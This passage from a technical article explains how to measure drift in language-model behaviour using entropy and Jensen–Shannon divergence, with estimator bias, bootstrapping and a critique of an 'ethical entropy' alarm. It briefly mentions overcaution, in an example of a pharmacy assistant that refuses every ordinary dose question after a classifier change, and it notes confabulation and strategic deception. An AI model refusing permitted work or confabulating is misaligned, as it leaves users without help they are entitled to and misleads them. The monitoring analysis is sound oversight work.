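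Merging categories can never raise the entropy. One of the properties from which Shannon derived his formula is that the total entropy equals the entropy between groups plus the average entropy within them, with each group weighted by its share of the answers. In the example, the judge's label merges groups A, B and C, which contain six of the eight answers and have an entropy of 1.459 bits among themselves. Group D has none within it, so

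1.906 = 0.811 + 0.75 × 1.459

An entropy is therefore meaningful only together with the categories behind it.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is entropy calculated over groups of answers that have the same meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed it in 2023. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) developed it into a way to detect confabulations, which the paper defines as wrong answers that vary arbitrarily between runs. For example, a model asked which protein a certain cancer drug targets may name the right variant in one run and a wrong variant in the next.

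The method samples several answers to a question and groups two answers together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. For example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about France's capital. A language model or a smaller program trained to recognise entailment checks whether the answers entail each other. The original version weights the groups by the answering model's probabilities. A discrete version uses only the number of answers in each group, so it also works for a model behind an API.

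Farquhar and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, with ten answers to each question. They used AUROC, the same measure as the AUC for Target's judges, to assess how well each score separated wrong answers from right ones. Guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy calculated from the probabilities of the word sequences without grouping them by meaning. The discrete version of semantic entropy performed about as well as the original.

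Two-way entailment can be too strict. One model, asked when a television service was launched, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in separate groups and reported uncertainty where there was probably none. Groups A and B in the shoe example are separate for the same reason, and merging them would lower the entropy from 1.91 to 1.50 bits. Farquhar and colleagues accept that grouping depends on context and judgment.

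Long answers cause a different problem, because two biographies of the same person may both be correct but mention different facts. For 21 biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers had a program split the text into 150 factual claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. The researchers computed the entropy over these answers and the original claim, then averaged it across all questions about that claim. Someone testing for drift can usually avoid this work by writing probes that ask for one thing.

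The later paper *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* applies Rényi's family of entropies to the same problem. It also gives a common explanation for confabulation, which is that models answer questions beyond their knowledge because training rewards a fluent answer more than an admission of ignorance.

Semantic entropy is most useful for drift testing when the tester cannot list the possible answers in advance. However, it groups each set of answers separately, so group A in March may not correspond to group A in June. To compare the answers themselves as well as their spread, the tester has to group both months' answers together or use fixed categories.

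### Token-level entropy and users' judgments

Some studies report a different measure, token-level entropy, which applies Shannon's formula to the model's probabilities for the next token. Calculating it requires access to those probabilities but not repeated answers.

Token-level entropy can be high even when the final answer is certain. If a model is equally likely to begin with "You" or "We" and both openings always lead to "30 days", the first token has an entropy of 1 bit and the final answer has an entropy of 0. The two entropies are equal only in special cases, such as when the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter and the software draws that letter from the same probabilities used to calculate the token-level entropy.

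In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared token-level scores and several other measures with people's judgments. Three open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave ten responses to each of 100 prompts. Half the prompts were questions about a short story and half were real requests to chatbots. The 2,976 participants each rated five pairs of responses for similarity of meaning on a six-point scale. A response's consistency score was its average similarity to the other nine, and a prompt's score was the average over its ten responses. The prompt's score is a graded version of the agreement score above, because it would be the share of matching pairs if people could rate a pair only as "same" or "different".

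The researchers used rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the responses in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. For single responses, the results were:

| Measure | Rank correlation with users' ratings |
|---|---|
| Average token-level entropy in the response | 0.71 |
| Highest token-level entropy in the response | 0.75 |
| Similarity from a sentence encoder | 0.80 |

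A sentence encoder converts each text into a list of numbers so that a program can compare meanings. An ensemble of 16 token-based scores, fitted to the users' ratings, reached 0.82 on responses left out of the fitting, about the same as the encoder, and agreed with users better than semantic entropy did. Wu and colleagues conclude that even the best automatic measures are too imperfect to replace human evaluation.

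When the researchers compared individual pairs of responses, the best of four similarity measures correlated less strongly with users' ratings for the real chatbot requests (0.57 to 0.70, depending on the model) than for the story questions (0.66 to 0.91). The paper gives two different counts of the distinct pairs that people rated, 2,938 and 756. The larger count fits the 14,880 ratings collected, at about five per pair.

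The study covered small models and short responses, and it did not test entropy over fixed categories such as "refuses" and "complies". Sorting responses into those categories requires a narrower judgment than deciding how alike two texts seem to a reader. The study's results are more relevant to open-ended probes, where a tester should compare some of the automatic groupings with people's judgments before relying on them.

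### Averaging over probes

A test with many probes needs one entropy for each probe and then an average,

H_avg = (1/Q) Σ_x H(p_x)

where Q is the number of probes and p_x is the response distribution for probe x. Putting all the answers together first gives a different quantity. Suppose a system refuses one probe in all 20 repeats and complies with another in all 20. Each has an entropy of 0 bits, so the average is 0. The pooled answers are 20 refusals and 20 compliances, which have an entropy of 1 bit, although the system was perfectly consistent.

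Pooling can also hide a large change. If the system later refuses each of the two probes in 10 of 20 repeats, the pooled counts are still 20 and 20 and the pooled entropy is still 1 bit. But the average entropy per probe has risen from 0 to 1 bit, the largest increase possible with two categories.

When every probe has the same number of repeats, pooled entropy is at least as high as the average entropy of the individual probes. The difference measures how much the probes' response distributions differ. It is a form of Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is used in a later section to compare dates. When comparing probes, the difference would mainly reflect the tester's choice of probes.

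Moore and colleagues deliberately compared a model's answers across questions. Their set contains about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics in four languages, with several wordings of each question. They asked a model each wording once, at temperature zero, and checked whether the answers took the same side across paraphrases, related questions, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions. An entropy over these answers is a pooled entropy with one answer per wording, so it can show whether the model's position changes when a question is reworded, but not whether it changes when the same wording is repeated.

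They preferred a measure based on Jensen–Shannon divergence because entropy used only the top answer to each question, so a model that barely favoured "yes" counted the same as one that was certain. Asking each question repeatedly largely removes this objection, since a model that barely favours "yes" will also answer "no" fairly often, and the answer counts will include both.

The divergence measure has a maximum of about 0.46 for questions with two possible positions, and a higher value means less consistency. Across related questions on US topics, Llama 3 averaged 0.19 and human participants averaged 0.29. The gap between people and models was smaller when entropy was used instead. People had given only yes-or-no answers, while the divergence for models was calculated from the probability of each option, so the original comparison probably made people look less consistent than they were.

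Llama 3's average also masked wide variation between topics, as the model scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights. A drift test should record the entropy of each probe, because a rise on one topic and an equal fall on another would leave the average unchanged.

### Consistency and correctness

Low entropy means that a system keeps giving the same kind of answer, which may be wrong every time. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They put 130 prompts to two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models, five times each at a temperature of 0.7. The prompts were 50 school mathematics problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions with a constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits. A program extracted the final answer from each response, and the most common answer to each prompt counted as the model's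 choice.

| Entropy of the five answers | Prompt–model pairs | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 421 | 40 (9.5%) |
| Above zero | 99 | 61 (61.6%) |

Any disagreement among the five answers was therefore a strong sign of an error. But all five answers agreed in 40 of the 101 errors, so no measure of consistency could have found those.

Entropy was a weaker warning sign for multiple-choice questions (AUROC 0.656) and mathematics (0.680) than for the constrained instructions (0.963). The 0.963 is weak evidence that entropy works as a warning sign, because the program sorted those responses by whether they met the constraint and so had already marked them right or wrong.

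Arana and colleagues also report that a system could decline to answer whenever the entropy exceeded a threshold, and that any threshold from 0 to 0.5 gave the same results. Every threshold in that range must select the same pairs, because the smallest possible entropy above zero for five answers is 0.5004 nats, from a 4/1 split. Arana and colleagues instead take the identical results as a sign that the exact choice hardly matters. With twenty answers, the smallest entropy above zero would be about 0.20 nats, and the choice would matter more.

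Their comparison with semantic entropy is also less informative than it appears. They conclude that grouping by meaning adds little for structured tasks because the two scores performed about equally. But their version of semantic entropy grouped answers by exact match after standardising the format, which they acknowledge is functionally the same as their own method, so the result doesn't show whether grouping by meaning would help with free text.

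Zhang and colleagues found an even larger gap between consistency and correctness. Most of their study concerns the values that 106 models express in survey answers, but they calculated entropy only for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on mathematics problems and on choosing an emoji for a social media post. Each model answered every question five times at a temperature of 0.2. Entropy was close to zero for mathematics, while more than half of the emoji questions produced at least two different answers.

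On the emoji task, the average share of the most common answer exceeded the average accuracy by 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3. Zhang and colleagues call this a "hallucination zone", in which models are consistent but wrong. The term is too strong for a task where several emojis may suit a post but only one counts as correct. Still, the result shows why a drift test that also aims to detect errors has to record accuracy separately from entropy.

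## How far an entropy estimate can be trusted

Statisticians call an entropy calculated from observed shares a plug-in estimate, because the shares stand in for the unknown probabilities. Plug-in estimates are too low on average. Suppose a system refuses a probe exactly half the time, so its true entropy is 1 bit, and a tester asks twice. The estimate is 0 bits if the two answers match and 1 bit if they differ. Each outcome is equally likely, so the average estimate is 0.5 bits, even though the observed refusal rate is correct on average.

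### The size of the error

Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, derive the size of this error. They split the plug-in estimate into two parts. One is the average of −ln p_k over the sampled answers, using the true probabilities, and it equals the true entropy on average. From this they subtract a measure of the distance between the observed shares p̂_k and the true probabilities. That distance is never negative, and for small differences it is about

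Σ_k (p̂_k − p_k)² / (2p_k)

With n repeats, the squared error of an observed share averages p_k(1 − p_k)/n. Each category therefore contributes (1 − p_k)/(2n), and the sum over K categories gives a bias of about

−(K − 1)/(2n) nats

With five categories, the entropy estimate is biased low by about 0.20 nats at 10 repeats and 0.04 at 50. A tester who used 10 repeats in March and 50 in June would see entropy rise by about 0.16 nats in a system that had not changed. Adding more probes would not remove this false rise, because the bias has the same sign in every probe. It would only reduce the random error, which would make the false rise look more certain. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) reports the same effect in simulations with equally likely categories, where the estimate kept rising with the number of samples although the distribution stayed fixed.

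The simplest remedy is to use the same number of repeats on both dates. If the June test already has 50 repeats, the tester can draw 10 of them at random, calculate their entropy, do this many times and compare the average with March's figure.

A small sample of n answers caps the entropy estimate at ln n and also limits it to a few possible values. Zhang and colleagues describe the entropies on their emoji task as a broad distribution with several peaks. Five answers per question can produce only seven different entropies, so some separate peaks were unavoidable.

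### When the approximation fails

The bias formula assumes every category appears several times in the sample. The table gives exact averages, in nats, for three systems with five categories.

| True probabilities | True entropy | Average estimate, 10 repeats | Average estimate, 50 repeats | Apparent rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each | 1.609 | 1.375 | 1.569 | 0.19 |
| 60%, and four at 10% | 1.228 | 0.993 | 1.186 | 0.19 |
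| 96%, and four at 1% | 0.223 | 0.127 | 0.183 | 0.06 |

For the system that gives one answer 96% of the time, the bias at 10 repeats is −0.10 nats, half what the formula predicts. Adding the formula's next term makes the prediction worse for this system. *Statistical Properties of the Entropy from Ordinal Patterns* (Chagas, Frery and colleagues, 2022) gives that term as (1 − Σ1/p_k)/(12n²). For the even split it is −0.02 and improves the approximation, but for the 96% system it is −0.33, which is larger in size than the whole entropy. Chagas and colleagues study patterns in time series, where the usual practice is to have at least 100 observations per category. For five categories that would mean 500 repeats of every probe, which few testers can run.

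### Corrections and better estimators

The Miller–Madow correction adds (K − 1)/(2n) to the entropy estimate. For the earlier split of 14/4/2, it raises the estimate from 0.802 to 0.852 nats, or from 1.157 to 1.229 bits.

Sources differ on what K should be. Arora and colleagues count all possible categories, while *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008) counts only those that occurred. Neither is accurate for the 96% system at 10 repeats, whose true entropy is 0.223 nats. Counting all five categories gives an average of 0.327, and counting only the observed ones gives 0.146. Counting all the categories defined in advance is better for comparing two dates, because with equal numbers of repeats the correction is the same on both dates and cancels out. A count of observed categories would change whenever a stray answer appeared.

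*Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) guarantees the size of the Miller–Madow error only when there are at least 15 samples per category, or 75 repeats for five categories. With far fewer samples, the correction can produce impossible values. In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), it lowered the average of one group of mutual information estimates from 2.586 bits to −1.153. Mutual information is calculated from entropies and cannot be negative. The uncorrected estimates varied least between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.002 bits, when they were close to the highest value they could take. Close agreement between repeated estimates is therefore not evidence that their bias is small.

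No entropy estimator is unbiased for every distribution, so the choice of estimator depends on the test. Arora and colleagues compared six estimators on 1,000 randomly drawn distributions. With five categories and ten samples, Miller–Madow had the lowest error. Most of their distributions were more spread out than the answers of a system that nearly always does the same thing, so the result applies best to borderline probes.

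McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, also simulated samples of ten. The James–Stein estimator, which pulls the observed shares towards an even split by an amount calculated from the data, did very well when the number of categories was no larger than the sample size, but was less reliable when it was larger. It therefore suits a drift test with a short, fixed list of categories.

The Chao–Shen estimator is a better choice when the tester groups answers by meaning and does not know how many groups exist. It uses the number of groups containing only one answer to estimate how much of the distribution the sample missed. If exactly one of eight answers is alone in its group, the estimated missing share is 1/8. The estimator reduces the observed shares by that proportion and gives extra weight to groups that a sample of this size could easily have missed. It fails when every answer is alone in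 its group, because the estimated missing share is then 100%.

In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) tested such corrections on five open-weight language models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared estimates from ten answers with a reference semantic entropy from 100 answers. On biomedical questions, the mean squared error was 1.64 to 2.04 for the plug-in estimate, depending on the model, 0.96 to 1.31 for Chao–Shen, and 0.69 to 0.83 for their own variant, which also uses the similarity of the answers to estimate the number of groups. The reference value used the models' own probabilities as weights, so some of the measured error may come from this difference in method rather than from the small sample.

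### Random error in one estimate

Apart from the bias, the estimate varies from one set of repeats to the next. Miao and Yu (2024), in *Some asymptotic behaviors for the plug-in estimator of entropy*, give the standard approximation for its variance in large samples,

[Σ_k p_k (ln p_k)² − H²] / n

which is the variance of the surprise −ln p_k divided by the number of repeats. For 14/4/2 the bracket is 0.494, so with 20 repeats the standard error is 0.16 nats on an estimate of 0.80. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.22 nats, which means that a single probe can reveal only a large change in entropy. Averaged over 200 similar probes, the standard error of the change falls to 0.016.

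The approximation breaks down near a uniform distribution. If all categories are equally likely, every answer is equally surprising and the formula gives a variance of zero. But twenty answers from a system that refuses exactly half the time will often split 12/8 or 9/11, so the estimate still varies. Chagas and colleagues give the next term in the variance as (K − 1)/(2n²), which makes the standard error about 0.035 nats in this example, where K = 2 and n = 20. Any error is an underestimate, because the true entropy is already the maximum possible.

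A unanimous result causes the same problem at the other end of the scale. Twenty refusals out of twenty give an estimated entropy and standard error of zero. But a system that complies with 14% of requests, and so has a true entropy of 0.40 nats, would refuse all twenty in about one test in twenty. Chagas and colleagues exclude both extremes from their normal approximation for this reason.

### Bootstrapping an interval

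The bootstrap uses the variation between probes instead of the variance formula. The tester calculates each probe's change in entropy from March to June. A program then draws a random sample of as many probes as the test contains, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It averages the changes in that sample. For example, five probes might change by 0, 0, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45 nats, an average of 0.15. One sample might contain both zeros, the 0.20 twice and the 0.45 once, with an average of 0.17. The program repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the sample averages form the interval.

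The answers from both dates stay with their probe, which preserves the precision gained by reusing probes. Paraphrases of one question should form a single unit. A real test needs far more than five probes, because the interval tends to be too narrow with only a few.

Resampling the individual answers instead would repeat the original bias. A category that contains one of twenty answers is missing from about 36% of resamples, so the resampled entropies are on average even lower than the first estimate. If all the answers to a probe fall in one category, the resampled entropies would not vary at all.

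Resampling probes does not remove bias either. If June had more repeats than March, the whole interval would shift upwards. McCabe and Huang used BCa, a more elaborate interval for skewed or biased statistics, for the error figures in their simulation. It cannot correct for unequal numbers of repeats, because the imbalance affects every probe and so cannot be detected from the resamples.

### Fadli's ethical entropy

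*Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (Fadli, 2025) proposes an automatic alarm based on entropy. The paper starts from a "Second Law of Intelligence", analogous to the second law of thermodynamics, under which an AI system's behaviour becomes more disordered unless continued "alignment work" prevents it. A trained classifier sorts the system's answers into five classes: helpful and aligned, helpful but misaligned, justified refusal, unjustified refusal, and irrelevant. "Ethical entropy" is the Shannon entropy of the distribution of answers across these classes.

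Fadli gave models from four families 100 prompts, half from a set of factual questions that invite false answers and half from a set of harmful requests, and ran each prompt 100 times at a temperature of 0.7. Average entropy was 0.70 nats for "base" models and 0.12 for tuned ones, which Fadli presents as strong evidence that tuning suppresses entropy.

A base model has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Meta publishes both base and tuned versions of Llama 3. For GPT-4, Fadli used OpenAI endpoints named gpt-4-base and gpt-4-turbo. No base versions of Claude 3.5 or Gemini 1.5 are public, so Fadli substituted Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro, earlier products that were already tuned assistants. Fadli acknowledges that these are proxies and show only relative differences. Only the Llama pair clearly compares a model before and after tuning, so the average of 0.70 does not describe untuned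 models in general.

The reported drift rates raise further doubts. They were 0.012 or 0.013 nats per step in all four families, whether the "base" was an untuned model or a finished product. Fadli simulated 1,000 steps and assumed a constant rate for the base models. At 0.013 nats per step, entropy would rise by 13 nats over the simulation, but entropy over five classes cannot exceed 1.609 nats.

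Classifier errors could also account for much of the 0.12 nats reported for tuned models. The classifier was 94.2% accurate overall and labelled 2.1% of helpful, aligned answers as misaligned. If those errors were random, a model that always gave helpful, aligned answers would appear to have an entropy of 0.10 nats. Fadli reports that adding 10% random label noise changed the entropy by less than 0.02 nats. This is hard to reconcile with the definition of entropy, since if all the answers had the same label, randomly relabelling 10% of them across the five classes would raise the entropy from zero to about 0.39 nats.

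### An alarm that responds to chance

Fadli's alarm takes 50 answers to each new prompt, calculates their entropy and compares it with the value for the previous prompt. If the two values differ by more than 0.001 nats, the program issues an alert and starts retraining the model. The published procedure also defines an entropy threshold of 0.2 nats and a window of 100 interactions, but never uses them.

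One deviating answer in 50 raises the estimate from 0 to 0.098 nats, about 98 times the permitted change. If an unchanged system gives a deviating answer 2% of the time, always in the same class, two consecutive estimates for the same prompt would differ by more than 0.001 nats about 69% of the time. In live use, successive prompts also differ, so a harmless factual question followed by a borderline request would usually set off the alarm even if the tester knew both response distributions exactly.

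The rule would also miss gradual change if the threshold limited the average rate of drift, as the accompanying text describes. In one simulated case, a chatbot's entropy rose from 0.32 to 0.68 nats over 500 interactions. That is about 0.0007 nats per interaction, so the system would count as stable under the rule even though its entropy more than doubled.

To save money, Fadli suggests taking only 20 to 50 answers for low-risk interactions and more when drift is suspected. With five classes, going from 20 answers to 100 changes the approximate bias from −0.10 to −0.02 nats. Taking more answers when drift is suspected would therefore raise the entropy estimate by up to about 0.08 nats even if the system's behaviour had not changed.

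Fadli concedes that the five classes may miss complex behaviour such as strategic deception, that the classifier introduces error, and that the method still needs testing on live systems. Another limitation Fadli notes is that one evaluation requires 10,000 answers. Fadli attributes 78% of the variance in the entropy measurements to the limited number of answers, but does not use this figure to set the alarm threshold.

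### What a usable rule would need

A usable alarm would compare the same probes on both dates, with the same settings, classifier and number of repeats. It would average the changes over all the probes and take its threshold from null tests. For example, the threshold could be a change larger than 99% of those in the null tests, adjusted for how often the tester checks for drift.

For the system with 2% deviating answers, sampling alone gives the change in average entropy a standard deviation of about 0.011 nats when 100 fixed probes are repeated 50 times each. A threshold of three standard deviations would be 0.033 nats, and ordinary variation between days could require a higher one. Lowering the threshold to Fadli's 0.001 nats would take more than 100,000 probes.

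The tester would also have to decide how large a change is worth acting on, because with enough answers even a trivial change will exceed the threshold. After an alert, the tester should repeat the test and read the answers that changed before anyone retrains the model.

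## Changes that entropy does not register

Suppose a system refuses 18 of 20 repeats of a probe in January and complies with the other two. In February it complies with 18 and refuses two. Users would notice the difference at once, but the entropy is 0.469 bits in both months. The formula adds one term for the 0.9 share and one for the 0.1 share, so the sum is the same whichever answer has the larger share.

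The other consistency scores also miss this change. The most common answer makes up 90% of responses in both months, and Σp² stays at 0.82. More repeats would not reveal the change, because the true entropies are equal. GPT-4's answers about prime numbers reversed in a similar way in 2023. To detect such a change, a tester has to compare each answer category's share in the two months.

### Jensen–Shannon divergence

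Let p be the response distribution in January, q the one in February, and m their average, so that m_k = (p_k + q_k)/2. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far the two months lie from this average:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ_k p_k log(p_k/m_k) + ½ Σ_k q_k log(q_k/m_k)

A category with a share of zero adds nothing to that month's sum. In the example, the average is an even split. January's sum is

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531

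February has the same two terms in the opposite order, so the divergence is 0.531 bits.

*Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2026) describes the measure as a standard tool in statistics and machine learning. It is symmetric, so swapping the months makes no difference. It is zero when the distributions are identical and has a maximum of log 2, or 1 bit, when they have no answer in common. Some programs instead return the square root, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, which would be 0.729 here, so a tester should check which one a program reports.

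### How the pooled entropy splits

The divergence has a simple relation to entropy. Writing log(p_k/m_k) as log p_k − log m_k, and doing the same for q, separates the formula into two parts. The terms in log p_k and log q_k add up to minus the average of the two entropies. The terms in log m_k add up to −Σ m_k log m_k, because half of p_k plus half of q_k is m_k. This is the entropy of the average distribution, so

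H(m) = ½[H(p) + H(q)] + JSD(p, q)

With equal numbers of repeats, H(m) is the entropy of all the pooled answers. The pooled answers in the example are 20 refusals and 20 compliances, so H(m) is 1 bit, which equals 0.469 + 0.531.

The average entropy measures how inconsistent the system was within each month. The divergence is the extra spread that comes from the difference between the months. It is also the average information that a single answer gives about its month, ranging from zero, when an answer gives no clue to whether it came from January or February, to 1 bit, when every answer identifies its month.

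Two systems that behave very differently can both have a pooled entropy of 1 bit. One refuses half the time in both months, so its entropy is 1 bit within months and 0 between them. The other always refuses in January and always complies in February, so its entropy is 0 within months and 1 bit between them. Moore and colleagues used token probabilities to make a similar distinction between a model that is evenly divided every time and one that gives opposite answers, each with certainty.

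The same mixture can arise within one assessment. If a provider has moved half its traffic to a new version, and the old version always refuses while the new one always complies, that day's entropy will be close to 1 bit even though each version is consistent. The tester may be able to separate the two groups and calculate the divergence between them if the answers were stored with times and version identifiers.

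If January has 20 answers and February has 60, pooling the raw answers gives February three times the weight, so the tester should instead average the two months' shares of each type of answer. As with entropy, the tester should calculate the divergence for each probe before averaging. For example, if a system always refuses one probe and always complies with another, then does the reverse a month later, the overall refusal rate stays at 50% and the average entropy at zero, but each probe has a divergence of 1 bit.

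Estimated divergences are also too high on average, because pooling the two months' answers doubles the sample size and halves the downward bias of the entropy estimate. For an unchanged system with n repeats in each month and K categories, the true divergence is zero but the estimate averages about (K − 1)/(4n) nats. With five categories and 20 repeats, this is 0.05 nats, or 0.07 bits. A divergence above zero is therefore not by itself evidence of change.

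### Total variation and Kullback–Leibler divergence

Total variation is easier to explain to people who don't work with logarithms. It is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σ|p_k − q_k|, and equals the smallest proportion of answers that must change category to turn one distribution into the other. In the example it is 0.8. The 2018 paper *The Differential Entropy of Mixtures* credits Lin with the result that the Jensen–Shannon divergence in bits never exceeds the total variation.

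The total variation is 0.05 whether a refusal rate rises from 50% to 55% or from zero to 5%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.0018 bits in the first case and 0.025 in the second, about 14 times as large. The divergence therefore suits a tester who cares most about answers that used to be absent or very rare.

Kullback–Leibler divergence compares one distribution directly with the other, without the average:

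KL(q‖p) = Σ_k q_k log(q_k/p_k)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric, and it becomes infinite if an answer appears in February that was absent in January. With 20 repeats this happens often, because an uncommon answer can easily be missing from one sample and present in the next. Replacing the zero share with a small number makes the result finite but dependent on the number chosen. If January has only refusals and February has 5% hedged answers, a replacement of 10⁻¹⁰ gives about 1.37 bits and one of 0.001 gives about 0.21 bits.

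Moore and colleagues chose the Jensen–Shannon divergence over Kullback–Leibler because it is symmetric and bounded. Rounding errors still sometimes made their program return infinity when one answer had all the probability, so they added 10⁻¹⁰ to every value and rescaled. All three measures need answers in matching categories. For free text that a tester cannot sort this way, energy distance is one alternative.

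### A measured example

Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, report a real case in which two sets of answers had nearly equal entropy but almost no overlap. They asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to name the best music album ever 50 times, each time in a new session, at a temperature of 0.8. They then repeated the question after a message about the user's musical taste, in some cases with a 20-word limit on the answer. The table shows the baseline and four of the variants, with divergence and total variation measured from the baseline.

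| Earlier message | Commonest album | Entropy in bits | Jensen–Shannon divergence in bits | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The Dark Side of the Moon, 90% | 0.469 | 0 | 0 |
| The Kinks | Village Green, 92% | 0.467 | 0.924 | 0.940 |
| The Kinks, "underrated" | Village Green, 100% | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Eminem | The Dark Side of the Moon, 100% | 0 | 0.052 | 0.100 |
| Tenacious D, "underrated", 20 words | The Dark Side of the Moon, 80% | 0.922 | 0.052 | 0.100 |

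When a message mentioned the Kinks, a Kinks album replaced the model's usual answer, but the entropy changed by only 0.002 bits. Two other messages reduced the entropy to zero. After one, the model always gave its usual answer, while after the other it always gave an album that had never appeared in the baseline.

Divergence is also incomplete on its own, because it does not show whether answers became more or less consistent. The Eminem and Tenacious D variations are equally far from the baseline by both measures, but the answers became more consistent in one case and less consistent in the other.

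The experiment covers one model, and the changes came from the prompt, not from the passage of time. Garcia-Lorite and Merino propose using the same comparison for monitoring, with either the previous date or the original baseline as the reference. The choice matters when drift is slow. If a refusal rate rises from 10% to 90% in eight equal monthly steps, the divergence between neighbouring months never exceeds about 0.014 bits, although the divergence between the first and last months is 0.531 bits. Comparing with the original baseline would reveal the drift much sooner.

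They also point out that a divergence does not show whether a change is desirable. To assess that, they suggest adding up the shares of answers the tester has marked as undesirable, or giving each answer a cost C_k and calculating the average cost, Σ p_k C_k. If complying with the January request was dangerous, the undesirable share rose from 10% to 90%, and that increase is more useful to an operator than the divergence of 0.531 bits.

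### What entropy adds

Entropy can reveal a change that a simpler record would miss. If a system's most common answer to a probe falls from 95% of repeats to 70%, and the rest all go to one alternative, entropy rises from 0.286 to 0.881 bits. A log of only the most common answer would have the same entry on both dates, and a tester who asks once per date would probably see no difference either. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) treats its answer-flip rate, the share of pairs of reworded questions with different answers, as a secondary measure, partly because it ignores shifts in confidence that leave the top answer unchanged.

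The Jensen–Shannon divergence for the same change is 0.085 bits. This shows that the distribution moved, but only entropy shows that the answers became less consistent. Entropy also does not require data from an earlier date, so a tester can calculate it for a new system, or when answers are grouped by meaning and the groups do not match the previous month's.

### Reading entropy and divergence together

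In the table below, "moved" means that the divergence is larger than null tests would lead the tester to expect.

| Average entropy | Response distributions | Possible meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Not moved | No visible change in the categories, though the content within a category may differ |
| Level | Moved | Answers have exchanged shares, a new answer has replaced an old one, or rises on some probes cancel falls on others |
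| Up | Moved, same commonest answer | More exceptions to the usual answer |
| Up | Moved, new commonest answer | A different usual answer, given less reliably, or two versions in service at once |
| Down | Moved, same commonest answer | Fewer exceptions, which is welcome only if the usual answer is right |
| Down | Moved, new commonest answer | The system has settled on a different answer, such as a uniform refusal or a new error |
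| Up or down | Not moved | Unequal numbers of repeats, or a shift too small for the divergence to show |

The last row can occur only in estimates if the distribution truly stayed the same, since identical shares have identical entropies.

The divergence, like entropy, can only register changes that the categories distinguish. In the shoe example, the divergence computed from the judge's labels would be zero if the assistant's answer changed from 30 days to 14. Merging categories never increases the divergence.

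Falls in entropy need particular care because they look like improvements. A pharmacy assistant might refuse 30% of ordinary questions about doses until a stricter safety classifier makes it refuse all of them. Entropy would fall from 0.881 bits to zero, and a dashboard that labels low entropy "consistent" would turn green even though the assistant no longer answered these questions. The divergence of 0.493 bits between the old and new responses would at least prompt someone to read them.

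Responses that repeat the same error also have low entropy. *Evaluation of GPT-based large language generative AI models as study aids* (2025) reports repeated tests of several chatbots on questions from Japan's licensing examination for dietitians. ChatGPT's answers varied less, though its accuracy was relatively low. Bing in its "Precise" mode was more accurate overall but did not reliably repeat its correct answers. The researchers therefore added an index that combines accuracy with the consistency of wrong answers.

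Similarly, entropy can rise when a system improves. If a system always gave the same wrong answer and now gives the right answer half the time and the old one otherwise, its entropy has risen from zero to 1 bit and its accuracy from zero to 50%.

### Entropy and divergence in sequentially fine-tuned models

Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, recorded both measures while deliberately changing models. They trained each of three open-weight models, all with about a billion parameters or fewer, on three tasks in turn: classifying central bank statements, answering school science questions and solving arithmetic problems. They used 500 training examples per task and trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and adjusts a small set of additional ones.

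After each task, they ran the model on a fixed reference set never used for training and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its next-token probabilities and those of the starting model. The divergence stays finite here because a language model gives every token a nonzero probability. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Model | After training on | Change in entropy from start | KL divergence from start | Average accuracy on the three tasks |
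|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Bank statements | +0.565 | 3.019 | 52.2% |
| Gemma | Science | +0.838 | 3.683 | 43.8% |
| Gemma | Arithmetic | +1.541 | 8.022 | 32.0% |
| Qwen | Bank statements | −0.304 | 0.469 | 52.4% |
| Qwen | Science | −0.414 | 0.371 | 61.0% |
| Qwen | Arithmetic | −0.158 | 3.269 | 59.1% |
| Llama | Bank statements | −0.696 | 0.489 | 53.7% |
| Llama | Science | −0.909 | 0.663 | 57.8% |
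| Llama | Arithmetic | −0.433 | 3.801 | 48.5% |

Gemma and Llama moved similar distances from their starting points, but their entropy changed in opposite directions. After the science task, Gemma was 3.683 from its starting point and its entropy had risen by 0.838. After the arithmetic task, Llama was 3.801 from its starting point and its entropy had fallen by 0.433.

The arithmetic results for Qwen and Llama are a more serious problem for monitoring entropy alone. During that training, both models' entropy moved back towards its original value, which could look like recovery, while the divergence rose from 0.371 to 3.269 in Qwen and from 0.663 to 3.801 in Llama.

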